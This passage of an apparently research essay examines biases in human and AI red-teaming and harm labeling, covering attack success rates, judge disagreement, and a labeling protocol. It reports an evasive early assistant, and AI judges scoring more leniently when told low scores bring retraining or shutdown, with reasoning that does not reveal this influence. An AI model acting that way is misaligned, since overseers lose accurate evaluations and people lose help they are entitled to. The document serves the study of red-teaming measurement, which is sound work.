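STAR's attackers concentrated on bias, racism and medicine because their instructions told them to. The open instructions in the other two projects didn't lead to broader coverage. Weidinger and colleagues note that participants in those projects clustered around subjects the organizers had not singled out. A focus on passwords makes sense for visitors to a hacker conference. But the projects also differed in their models, participants and dates, so we can't attribute all of the differences to the instructions.

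The last row of the table is the most worrying for a developer. Advice and recommendations made up almost a third of the conversations that users flagged, but about 1 percent or less of each red-teaming sample. Users may flag bad advice often because they ask for advice often. Still, people whose job is to make a chatbot say bad things are unlikely to ask it for everyday advice, such as which laptop to buy.

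Ganguli and colleagues describe a similar gap. Their models were trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks on the models' coding ability. They considered mentioning such attacks in the instructions but left them out to encourage creativity. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that none of the workers had used.

Workers may have taken "obnoxious" and "offensive" as hints about which failures Anthropic had in mind. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and nonviolent unethical behavior such as lying. Of these, attacks about nonviolent unethical behavior succeeded relatively often, so the failures people looked for most were not always the ones the models produced most readily.

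Requesters' own ideas of harm influence the search before any attacker reads the instructions. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets. The interviewees' professional backgrounds affected whether they saw the work as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. The researchers conclude that practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is. A red-teamer who is eager to please the requester will overlook the same things.

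A requester can also change what counts as harmful partway through a project. Bai and colleagues sent their regular workers a message suggesting new things to try, including treating confident factual errors as harmful. A team comparing results from before and after such a message could mistake a broader definition of harm for a less safe model.

### Attackers as judges of their own success

Anthropic's red-teamers rated their own success, so each rating covered their performance as well as the assistant's behavior. Someone who wants to look competent might count a mildly rude reply as a success, and someone who feels uneasy about getting a vile reply might play it down. On average, red-teamers considered about 35 percent of their attempts successful.

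Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the attacker and the reviewers was only 0.32 on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Attackers apparently saw their own work a little differently from outsiders. But agreement would be lower whether attackers were too generous or too harsh, so these figures don't show which way any bias went. The reviewers could also have shared a bias, because they had the same instructions and talked with one another and the researchers in a group chat.

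The attackers' self-ratings showed no clear difference in safety between larger and smaller models. The study's other measure, scores from a harmlessness reward model, indicated that models trained with RLHF were harder to attack the larger they were.

The attackers may have missed a real improvement because they judged success relative to effort. A small lapse by a model that resists attack can feel like as much of an achievement as a serious one by a model that gives in easily. The reward model isn't an independent measure either, because Anthropic trained it on red-teamers' choices and then trained the RLHF models to score well on it. Any bias in those choices would therefore affect both the models and the measure of their safety. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they expected the RLHF models to look harmless by this measure because the models were trained to do so.

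Another problem was that workers marked the more harmful of two replies, and Bai and colleagues recorded the other as better. A worker who marks an insult as more harmful than an evasive non-answer has not endorsed the non-answer, but a reward model trained on these data learns to score it higher. This may partly explain why Anthropic's early assistant became evasive, and it could happen even if workers had no wish to please or to look responsible.

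Because the conversation continued from the more harmful reply, the data also contained many exchanges that got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend having people choose the better reply instead.

They also compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs of replies. The two groups agreed on about 63 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The pairs came from both the helpfulness and the red-teaming tasks, so this figure doesn't measure agreement about harm alone. It suggests that leaving "harmful" and "helpful" undefined gave workers a lot of room to interpret the terms themselves.

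### Independent judges and matched judges

In STAR, attackers recorded whether they thought the chatbot had broken the rule, but the main judgment came from two other people, who each gave a rating on a four-point scale and explained it. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read both explanations and gave another rating. The instructions told the arbitrator that neither of the first two raters would learn the decision, which removed one reason to be diplomatic.

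Some disagreements were about what the rules meant, such as whether a fictional story can promote a stereotype. Others were about blame, because some judges thought that a chatbot hadn't really broken a rule if the attacker had forced or tricked it into a harmful answer. Attackers who rate their own conversations have a personal stake in that question, since blaming the chatbot makes them look more successful and less responsible.

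STAR also sends conversations that target a demographic group to judges who belong to it. To test this, Weidinger and colleagues collected some ratings from outsiders as well:

| Rule | Members who saw a violation | Outsiders who saw a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. The combined rates for both rules were 45 and 39 percent. The paper's text gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30 percent, which can't be right if the rate was 41 percent for each rule.

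Members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, so they may have recognized harms that outsiders missed. But the instructions for matched judges said that members of a group are best placed to assess harm to it, and that the researchers might be concerned about the chatbot repeating stereotypes. A judge who reads this knows the researchers value their sensitivity. If harm judgments follow a normal curve, the hate speech gap is about 0.23 SD, close to the average effect of 0.21 that the meta-analysis of demand effects found for openly stating a hypothesis. Unless outsiders read an equivalent message, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from members' experience and how much from the instructions.

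*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a 2024 workshop proposal, suggests that red-teamers' identities may influence AI systems in subtle ways. In STAR, however, matching attackers to the target group had no clear effect on the attacks themselves. Attackers who belonged to the group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26 percent of conversations, compared with 29 percent for other attackers, a difference that could easily be chance.

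### Paying for attempts, successes or time

Anthropic paid MTurk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and Upwork freelancers $20 an hour. The only bonuses Bai and colleagues mention compensated MTurk workers for technical problems. So neither group had a direct financial reason to exaggerate its success, but MTurk workers had a reason to hurry, because someone who completed four sets an hour instead of two would earn $30 to $38 instead of $15 to $19.

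Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers wrote a single template and changed a word or two each time, which produced many attempts with little thought about whether they were useful. About 50 workers made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, or around 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. If one of the 50 had a favorite trick or subject, it could appear in the data hundreds of times. The main comparisons between models held up when the researchers adjusted for differences in workers' skill, but this adjustment can't reveal failures that nobody looked for.

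A bonus for each success would strengthen the incentive to repeat. Suppose a requester pays w for a set of n attempts plus a bonus b for each success. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and a set takes t hours, then

hourly pay = (w + n × b × p) / t

Suppose a set of n = 5 attempts pays w = $8, plus a bonus of b = $1 per success. A worker who looks for new kinds of failure might succeed 10 percent of the time and need half an hour per set, which pays $17 an hour. Repeating a known failure might work 80 percent of the time and take 15 minutes per set, which pays $48 an hour. Without the bonus, the two approaches would pay $16 and $32 an hour, so the bonus raises the pay advantage of repetition from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2.8. It also gives attackers who grade their own attempts a reason to report false successes.

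Access to future work is also an incentive. Bai and colleagues chose their regular workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and discouraged repetition. This gives workers a reason not to reuse templates, but it also rewards them for being interesting to the researchers. The researchers suspect that workers who had done the task many times moved on to more esoteric conversations, which may be less relevant to what ordinary users do.

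STAR paid attackers for their time, at or above the local living wage, so they had no reason to rush and little reason to stop. The researchers encouraged conversations of 10 to 15 turns, and the average was 16.4. Longer conversations can uncover problems that short ones miss, but they also give a chatbot more chances to fail, which matters when comparing success rates.

### Attacks that people would rather not write

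To test for racist output, a red-teamer may have to write like a racist. STAR's instructions told red-teamers that the task might feel uncomfortable, thanked them for doing it, explained that it would make chatbots safer for millions of users, and promised that nobody would ever attribute the text to them. The promise can reduce their fear of what others would think, but not their dislike of seeing themselves write such things.

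In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems for a living. Nine of the 67 people in their 2023 survey and seven of the 22 they interviewed did red-teaming. They report that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. One red-teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they could think, "I didn't come up with this". There were too few red-teamers to show how common such feelings are, but the study shows that success can threaten a person's self-image. Attackers who feel this way may stop early, choose milder subjects or avoid improving on an attack that nearly worked.

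Protecting red-teamers can also narrow the range of subjects they cover. Ganguli and colleagues told workers to choose only subjects they could tolerate. In the sample of 1,000 attacks, child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the rarest subjects. Workers may have avoided these subjects, or may not have thought of them because they had been asked for offensive speech. In either case, a small number of reported failures is weak evidence of how a model handles these subjects.

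It is also hard to find out how disturbing the work is. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that their workers enjoyed it and did not experience significant negative emotions, but the survey they describe in detail went to the people who reviewed the conversations, not to the attackers. A pool of 15 reviewers gave 49 responses, rating their feelings from 0 to 4. The average was 0.24 for feeling ashamed and 0.31 for feeling upset. The average for shame could be that low even if three of the 49 ratings were 4 and the rest were 0.

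The reviewers had reason to answer the optional survey positively, because the researchers sent it through the same group chat they used for instructions and support. One reviewer answered, "I love being part of a team to further train and advance this AI." Reviewers could also skip conversations after seeing a preview, so the survey doesn't show how they would feel if they had to read everything.

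Other accounts are much more negative. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) quote two red-teamers who wrote that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". They argue that acting out harm differs from looking at it, citing evidence from other settings. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, for example, people who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. This makes distress among red-teamers plausible, but the paper contains no new measurements, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that little empirical research exists on the subject.

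Interviews can create the opposite demand effect from the group chat. *Organization Matters* (2025) asked red-teamers, "How does your organization protect your mental health when exposed to harmful content?" The question assumes that people need protection, so someone who enjoys the work may feel expected to mention some difficulty. Neither the positive survey answers nor the difficulties described in interviews give a reliable rate of distress.

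All nine red-teamers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, and five had used it. The other four may not have needed help, or may not have wanted to admit that they did. Hiding distress can affect the results as well as the red-teamers' health. One interviewee, speaking about content work in general, said that becoming hardened to harmful material can cloud a person's judgment. A hardened red-teamer might no longer report an output that would shock most users.

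### What can an attack success rate mean?

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. When people choose their own attacks, it depends on what they choose:

success rate = sum over all kinds of attack of (share of attempts × success rate for that kind)

Suppose a model fails on 40 percent of easy attacks and 5 percent of difficult ones. If 80 percent of the attempts are easy, the overall failure rate is 33 percent. If the requester changes the pay so that only 20 percent are easy, the overall rate falls to 12 percent, although the model is the same. Anthropic's figure of 35 percent therefore describes its workers' attempts under its instructions and pay. It isn't an estimate of how often a user, even a malicious one, would get a harmful answer.

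The rate also depends on how many chances each attempt includes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a study that credited one automated method with a success if the best of 392 responses was harmful, but gave its rival a single response. If a response is harmful with probability p, and responses are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in K tries is

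1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1 percent and K is 392, the chance is 98 percent. Similarly, a conversation with more replies is more likely to include a harmful one. In Anthropic's task, a four-turn conversation contained eight replies, two per turn. If each reply had a 5 percent chance of being harmful, 34 percent of conversations would contain at least one harmful reply, compared with 19 percent if there were only one reply per turn.

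Mistakes by the judge distort the rate further. Chouldechova and colleagues express this as

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge wrongly counts as successes. When real successes are rare, attackers who judge their own attempts a little generously can produce mostly false claims of success. For example, if attackers succeed 5 percent of the time, recognize 90 percent of their successes and also claim 10 percent of their failures, the measured success rate is 14 percent, and about two-thirds of the claimed successes are false.

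A comparison of two models can be unfair even when the same judge scores both. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each model succeed, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time for each. But the judge counts more failed attacks as successes with one model and misses more successes with the other, so the measured success rates are 60 and 46 percent. This could happen with human attackers if one model refuses bluntly and the other at length, since a long refusal may look more like a partial answer.

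Some red-teaming attempts are counted as successes even though nothing harmful happened. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a published study and found harmless questions among them, including one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, but the original study had reported success rates above 80 percent for this category and treated them as a safety problem.

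Recent red-teaming studies often use software to judge whether an attack succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers collected in June 2025. Only 13 used human judges, 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave no definition. The researchers also applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two models. When one of the researchers labeled the responses, the attack success rates were 4.2 and 5.0 percent, with no clear difference between the models. One automated judge gave rates of 4.4 and 1.9 percent and another gave 3.5 and 7.7 percent, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

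All eight judges agreed on 928 of the responses, nearly all of them failures. The human judge considered 48 responses successful, and 39 of those were among the 112 on which the judges disagreed. So a high overall rate of agreement can hide disagreement about most of the successful responses.

Wan and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to two different questions: whether the model did what the attacker asked, and whether the result could cause harm. A fake news story might be what the attacker asked for but too absurd to cause harm. Human red-teamers face the same ambiguity if their instructions only ask them to make an assistant "say something bad". They may also be unable to judge whether a response could cause harm. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their workers knew enough chemistry to tell whether instructions for making a drug or a bomb would work.

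Success rates are most informative when compared within a single project. If the requester assigns attackers to models at random, doesn't tell them which model they are facing, and keeps the instructions, pay, judges and number of chances the same, a lower rate is good evidence that a model resists those attackers better. Anthropic met several of these conditions. Its workers didn't know which model they had, and they found it especially hard to succeed against models that generated 16 replies and showed only the two least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues believe these models resisted attacks largely by being evasive, so even a fair comparison of success rates doesn't show which assistant is better.

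Red-teaming can also be useful without a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that its traditional purpose is to prove that a failure is possible. One confirmed harmful output is enough to do this, regardless of how much the attacker earned, how many attempts it took or whom they wanted to impress. Finding no such output proves much less, especially on subjects that the instructions left out or that attackers didn't want to write about.

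## Do AI labelers or AI suggestions remove these biases?

Replacing human labelers with language models avoids fatigue and the risk of losing pay, but models make large errors of their own when they label harm. Different models err in different directions, and having people check a model's labels corrects only some of these errors.

Researchers who report social desirability bias in language models usually mean only that the models' answers lean toward what society approves of, whatever the cause, not that the models wish to look good.

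### Opposite errors on the same tweets

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, compared labels from three small open models with existing human labels on six sets of tweets covering hate speech, offensive language, views on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. The models were versions of Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters each, so they are much weaker than today's leading models.

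With a plain instruction, Zephyr missed 73 percent of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the others. On hate speech, Mistral missed 5 percent of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 60 percent of the harmless ones, and Qwen wrongly flagged 53 percent. Kotte attributes both the misses and the false flags to social desirability, since a model might avoid an unpleasant label or overuse it because omitting it could look permissive.

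An explanation is hard to refute if it fits both too few flags and too many. The prompts also asked about hate speech without defining it, so a model with a broader idea of hate than the original labelers would make the same false positives. The audit is better evidence of the errors than of their cause, and Kotte doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of training.

Kotte tried four prompt frames. The neutral frame contained only the task. The safety frame described the model as "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm" and said it was being evaluated for alignment with human values. This frame therefore both hinted at what the requester wanted and implied an audience. The depersonalized frame called the model a text-classification function and told it not to give opinions. The last frame asked for brief step-by-step reasoning before the label. The table shows the percentage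 of tweets that each model labeled as hate speech or as opposing abortion.

| Label and model | Human labels | Neutral | Safety | Depersonalized | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: Zephyr | 43.0 | 43.0 | 40.4 | 36.6 | 47.0 |
| Hate speech: Mistral | 43.0 | 75.2 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 65.0 |
| Hate speech: Qwen | 43.0 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| Against abortion: Zephyr | 67.5 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
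| Against abortion: Mistral | 67.5 | 43.9 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 53.9 |
| Against abortion: Qwen | 67.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 47.1 | 40.7 |

All three models flagged slightly less hate speech under the safety frame, although one might expect talk of safety to produce more flags. They also flagged less under the depersonalized frame, so something other than the mention of safety may have lowered the rate. Some of the changes are tiny. Qwen's rate fell by 2 percentage points, a net change of ten tweets out of 500.

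On abortion, the safety frame moved Zephyr's and Mistral's estimates further from the human figure and Qwen's slightly closer to it. Every model underestimated opposition under every frame, largely because it labeled opposing tweets as taking no position. The models may have avoided strong political labels or failed to recognize opposition that short tweets expressed indirectly.

Zephyr's estimate of hate speech under the neutral frame matched the human figure exactly, but only because its errors canceled out. It missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 percent of the others:

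0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 = 0.43

Step-by-step reasoning cut the miss rate to 20.2 percent, and Kotte's figures imply that the false alarm rate also fell, to about 22 percent. Although the individual labels improved, the estimated share of hate speech rose to 47 percent and looked less accurate, so a team that checked only that share would have chosen the wrong prompt.

### Why repeated runs can agree on a shifted answer

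In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large 3, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. People had already labeled these tweets in Kern and colleagues' experiment on different versions of a labeling task.

The researchers combined three choices into 12 task designs. They asked the two questions separately, or together in either order. They showed the models one or six tweets at a time, and they either did or didn't ask for a confidence score. The definitions stayed the same, and each model labeled every tweet three times under each design.

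Repeated runs of the same design agreed closely, with a median kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.91. Between designs, the median fell to 0.76. A simple model shows why:

flag the tweet if apparent harm + design shift + noise > cutoff

Averaging more runs of an AI labeler makes an estimate more stable by reducing random noise. It doesn't remove the shift caused by the task's design, just as averaging more human labels doesn't remove a bias that the labelers share.

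Showing models six tweets at once lowered the share they labeled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. Neither change suggests which label the requester prefers, so these look like framing effects rather than demand effects. They are hard to predict, because showing six tweets at once raised the hate speech rate in three models and lowered it in four. Across all combinations of model and design, the hate speech rate ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent.

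The usual margin of error for the estimated share of hate speech in 3,000 tweets would be about 1.7 percentage points. It grows to 11.4 points when it includes variation between runs and designs, and to 17.7 points when it also includes the choice of model. A random sample of 27 tweets would have a 17.7-point margin from sampling error alone.

People's labels varied somewhat less with the design of the task than the models' labels did. Across versions of the task, the standard deviation of people's labeling rates was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech, compared with 4.6 and 5.1 for the models in designs without confidence scores. This comparison is rough because the human and AI versions weren't identical. But asking both questions together lowered people's rate of offensive labels by 6.0 points and raised the models' rate by 2.7, so a pilot study with people may not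 predict even the direction of a model's response.

The confidence scores don't solve the problem either. They were closer to the rate at which a model agreed with its own other labels than to the rate at which it agreed with people. So a model can be confident and consistent while applying a standard that the requester doesn't share.

Repeated runs may also agree less when the choice is close. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an AI judge compared the answers of two closely matched models, and 21.2 percent of its outcomes on individual prompts changed in an identical rerun. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because most changes canceled out.

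### Does an AI judge apply the requester's standard?

In principle, a requester can replace an AI judge's idea of harm with a written rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that when the rule became more lenient, four models changed between 32 and 71 percent of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. They changed their verdicts more often on ambiguous cases than on clear ones.

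*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The 13 judges it tested could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their built-in one. The two findings are compatible if relaxing a familiar standard is easier for a model than adopting an unfamiliar one. A hospital that wants a chatbot to give nurses frank advice about drug doses would then need to check that the judge follows the hospital's rule.

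More detailed instructions can change which errors a judge makes without reducing their number. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models as judges of whether answers were accurate. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, but the judges' accuracy rarely changed much.

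An AI judge's scores can also depend on what it is told they will be used for. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told AI judges that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained or shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users. All three messages generally made the judges score the same answers more leniently, by up to about 10 points.

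Weighing the consequences doesn't explain this well. The threat of a shutdown is a reason to flag less, because it makes a false alarm worse. But release to millions is a reason to flag more, because it makes a missed harm worse, and the judges mostly flagged less then too. A keyword search of one judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading a judge's reasoning may not reveal that such a message influenced it.

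### Flattering answers to personality tests

Earlier evidence of social desirability in models comes from questionnaires. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) gave models a 100-item personality test and varied how many questions they saw at once. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions at once instead of one, its scores on the five traits moved in the desirable direction by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. For example, it scored higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism.

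GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognize a personality test from five questions more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test made its answers more flattering, even when it saw only one question. Roughly half of this shift remained when every item was phrased in the negative, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't explain all of it.

Part of the shift may instead have occurred because GPT-4 gave noncommittal answers when it saw one question at a time and more definite answers when it had more context. Most of its single-question trait scores were near the middle of the scale.

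A similar doubt applies to *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026). Four models from the GPT-4o and o1 families played a random member of the public and answered questions about anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle. In 14 of 16 comparisons, their answers were more desirable when they received a whole questionnaire at once than when they received one question at a time. But for anxiety, the more desirable answers were also more realistic. The models' anxiety scores averaged 8 to 10 out of 21 with the whole questionnaire and 13 to 16 with single questions, while the general population averages about 3.

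Later models still describe themselves favorably. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 0.8 to 1.6 human standard deviations more favorably than people on four of the Big Five personality traits, and about the same as people on extraversion. These scores don't show whether GPT-5 changes its answers when it recognizes a test.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, asked nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families to answer as 50 invented people, either honestly or to make a good impression. With ordinary rating scales, all nine gave more flattering answers on all five traits when asked to make a good impression. When the models instead compared two equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. The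 experiment does not show how often these models give flattering answers unasked.

Pairing the statements reduced the bias because neither statement was more flattering than the other. Pairs in harm labeling are rarely this balanced, because a refusal usually looks more responsible than a detailed chemistry answer. A model labeling harm is also judging someone else's text rather than describing its own character, so the personality results are only indirect evidence about harm labels.

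### People who check an AI's suggestions

Many teams have a model suggest labels and ask people to correct them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with 2,784 people on a task that had correct answers. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and included deliberate errors.

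The experiment randomly varied three conditions. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth.

On the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions, people judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. How many errors they caught depended on the kind of error:

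| Error in the suggestion | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelled figure, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the definitions | 31% |

The last row is probably the most relevant to harm, because deciding whether an answer is harmful usually means applying a definition. If reviewers checked Mistral's hate speech labels from Kotte's audit, never overturned a correct one, and caught 77 percent of the errors, the estimated share of hate speech would fall from 75 to 50 percent. Catching only 31 percent of the errors would lower it to 65 percent, still far above the 43 percent in the human labels.

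Having to enter a correction made people reject fewer suggestions, both right and wrong ones. Accuracy was 68 percent with this requirement and 66 percent without it, but there was no difference in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a clear effect.

People who liked AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate than skeptics. However, most of the scored suggestions were wrong, which gave skeptics an advantage. Rejecting every suggestion would have produced an accuracy of 57 percent, and accepting every suggestion 43 percent. For example, a skeptic who rejects 70 percent of wrong suggestions and 30 percent of right ones would be 70 percent accurate in this experiment, while an enthusiast who rejects 60 percent of wrong suggestions and 20 percent of right ones would be 69 percent accurate.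 If the AI were right 90 percent of the time, the skeptic would still be 70 percent accurate, but the enthusiast would be 78 percent accurate.

### Information, anchor or hint?

An AI suggestion works as information if the labeler thinks the model is probably right. It works as an anchor if the labeler starts from it and adjusts too little. It can produce a demand effect if the labeler takes it as a hint about the answer the requester expects.

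Beck and colleagues' results don't clearly favor one explanation. If people were treating the suggestions as information, three wrong ones at the start should have reduced their trust, but only among people who noticed the errors. For a table from BlackBerry, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and 79 percent of people rejected it, which is evidence against the suggestions acting as a strong anchor or hint. Everyone received suggestions, so we can't tell how many errors people would have made on their own.

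*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included a group that saw no suggestions. In the study, 410 people read excerpts from community conversations and tagged them with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. The other groups saw tags labeled "Suggested tags" or "Suggested tags from AI", or tags already highlighted on the screen. People who saw suggestions often took them, which significantly changed the distribution of tags. They also felt more confident but didn't work faster.

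Unlabeled suggestions could seem to come from the requester, so naming the AI as their source might make people less likely to treat them as hints about what the requester wants. People rated the suggestions as similarly helpful in every format, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't treat them as hints, since people can find a suggestion helpful because it hints at what the requester wants. Workers may also reject good suggestions to look independent when an evaluator can see how often they follow the AI, as in Almog's experiments.

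AI suggestions can make a model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues found that models scored significantly higher when evaluated against labels from people who had seen AI suggestions. Suppose a model agrees with independent labelers on 60 percent of items. If labelers who see its suggestions adopt them on half of the remaining items, measured agreement rises to 80 percent although the model hasn't improved.

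### What a model avoids, inherits and adds

An AI labeler avoids the biases that depend on a worker's circumstances, such as fear of having work rejected or distress at disturbing material. A requester can also start a new session for every output, so that earlier outputs don't influence later labels. If the requester shows several outputs at once to save money, the outputs can affect one another's labels.

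Models may still inherit people's prejudices from their training text. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models questions without giving them the information needed to answer. When the models guessed anyway, all eleven leaned toward stereotypes overall, most strongly about age and physical appearance.

Weeber and colleagues hypothesize that training a model to follow instructions may make it more likely to give socially approved answers when a question openly mentions a sensitive group. They asked people and models how likely they would be, as landlords, to invite various applicants to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than cisgender men on a five-point scale. A large Llama model rated trans women 0.18 points lower before this training and 0.05 points higher afterwards. But a Mistral model already favored trans women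 by 0.17 points before the training, so the training can't explain every case.

Biases could also spread through preference data. A model that has learned from labelers' choices to prefer refusals could pass that preference on when it labels data for the next model. None of these experiments traced a bias being passed on this way.

Using models also concentrates errors, because repeated runs of one model share the same bias, while different people's biases partly cancel out. Combining different models helps only if they aren't biased in the same direction. If the three models in Kotte's audit had made independent errors, a majority vote would still have flagged about 44 percent of the harmless tweets as hate speech. The share would have been higher if Mistral and Qwen tended to misjudge the same tweets.

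## How can a safety project measure and reduce these effects?

A safety project can measure demand effects by randomly assigning labelers to hear different accounts of what the requester expects, then comparing their labels. Social desirability bias needs separate tests, because labelers who want to look responsible may flag too much regardless of what the requester expects.

### A protocol for a harm-labeling project

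Suppose a company wants to know how often its two chatbots, A and B, give harmful answers. It collects 500 prompts and each chatbot's answer to every prompt. Each labeler sees 20 answers to different prompts, rates the harm of each from 0 to 100, and says whether they would call it harmful. The company spreads the answers evenly across the groups.

The protocol adapts the demand treatments of de Quidt and colleagues. A third of the labelers read nothing about expectations. Another third read, "We expect people who see these instructions to mark more answers as harmful than they normally would." The rest read the same sentence with "fewer" in place of "more".

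A simpler sentence, "We expect more items to be harmful", would be worse because it describes the answers being labeled. Labelers who were unsure about an answer could reasonably treat the sentence as evidence, even if they had no wish to please. The company would also be lying to at least one group if it told one to expect more harmful items and the other to expect fewer. But it can honestly expect each group's labels to shift in the direction stated in the sentence that group reads.

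The company randomizes the stated purpose independently. Everyone reads that their ratings may help train and test AI systems, and half also read that the project aims to protect the public from harmful AI. This makes six groups. At the end, labelers say what they think the company wanted. The analysis should still keep every labeler in their original group, whatever they answer, because people who notice a sentence about expectations may differ from those who don't.

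The company then makes three comparisons:

- **Labels.** Do the average rating and the flagged share differ between groups?
- **Rankings.** Does the same chatbot look safer in every group? Does the order of the 1,000 answers differ more between groups than between random halves of one group?
- **Reward models.** If the company trains a reward model on each group's ratings, do the models differ in how much higher they score refusals than informative answers to new prompts?

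A shift that raised all ratings equally would cancel out in the last comparison, but refusals may be rated so close to zero that their ratings can barely move. Suppose the word "more" raises the average harm rating of informative answers from 30 to 34 and that of refusals from 5 to 5.5. The gap grows from 25 points to 28.5, and a reward model trained on these ratings would penalize informative answers more heavily. Reward models trained on the same data also differ by chance, so the company should train several models per group on resampled labels. With only 500 pairs of answers, it could easily miss a small difference.

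### How many labelers?

The number of labelers needed for each sentence is

n = [2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²] × [1 + (m − 1)r] / m

Here d is the gap to detect, in standard deviations, and m is the number of answers each labeler rates. r is the correlation between ratings by the same labeler after subtracting each answer's average rating. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, meaning a 20 percent chance of missing a real gap of size d.

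De Quidt and colleagues found an average gap of 0.13 SD with their weak wording. For a gap of that size, the first part of the formula gives about 930. If each labeler rates 20 answers and r is 0.3, the second part is 6.7/20, or 0.335, and multiplying by it reduces the number to about 310.

| Gap to detect | Labelers per group, 1 answer each | Labelers per group, 20 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 SD (favor wording, original study) | 44 | 15 |
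| 0.2 SD (favor wording, later online samples) | 390 | 130 |
| 0.13 SD (weak wording) | 930 | 310 |
| 0.065 SD (half the weak gap) | 3,700 | 1,240 |

With 310 labelers for each of the three sentences, the project has 930 labelers and 18,600 ratings. At 30 seconds per rating, that is 155 hours of paid work. Asking each person for more ratings would hardly help, since even 100 each would only reduce the number of labelers needed per sentence from 310 to about 285. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption that a pilot should check. The company would need about 135 labelers per sentence if the correlation were 0.1 and about 490 if it were 0.5.

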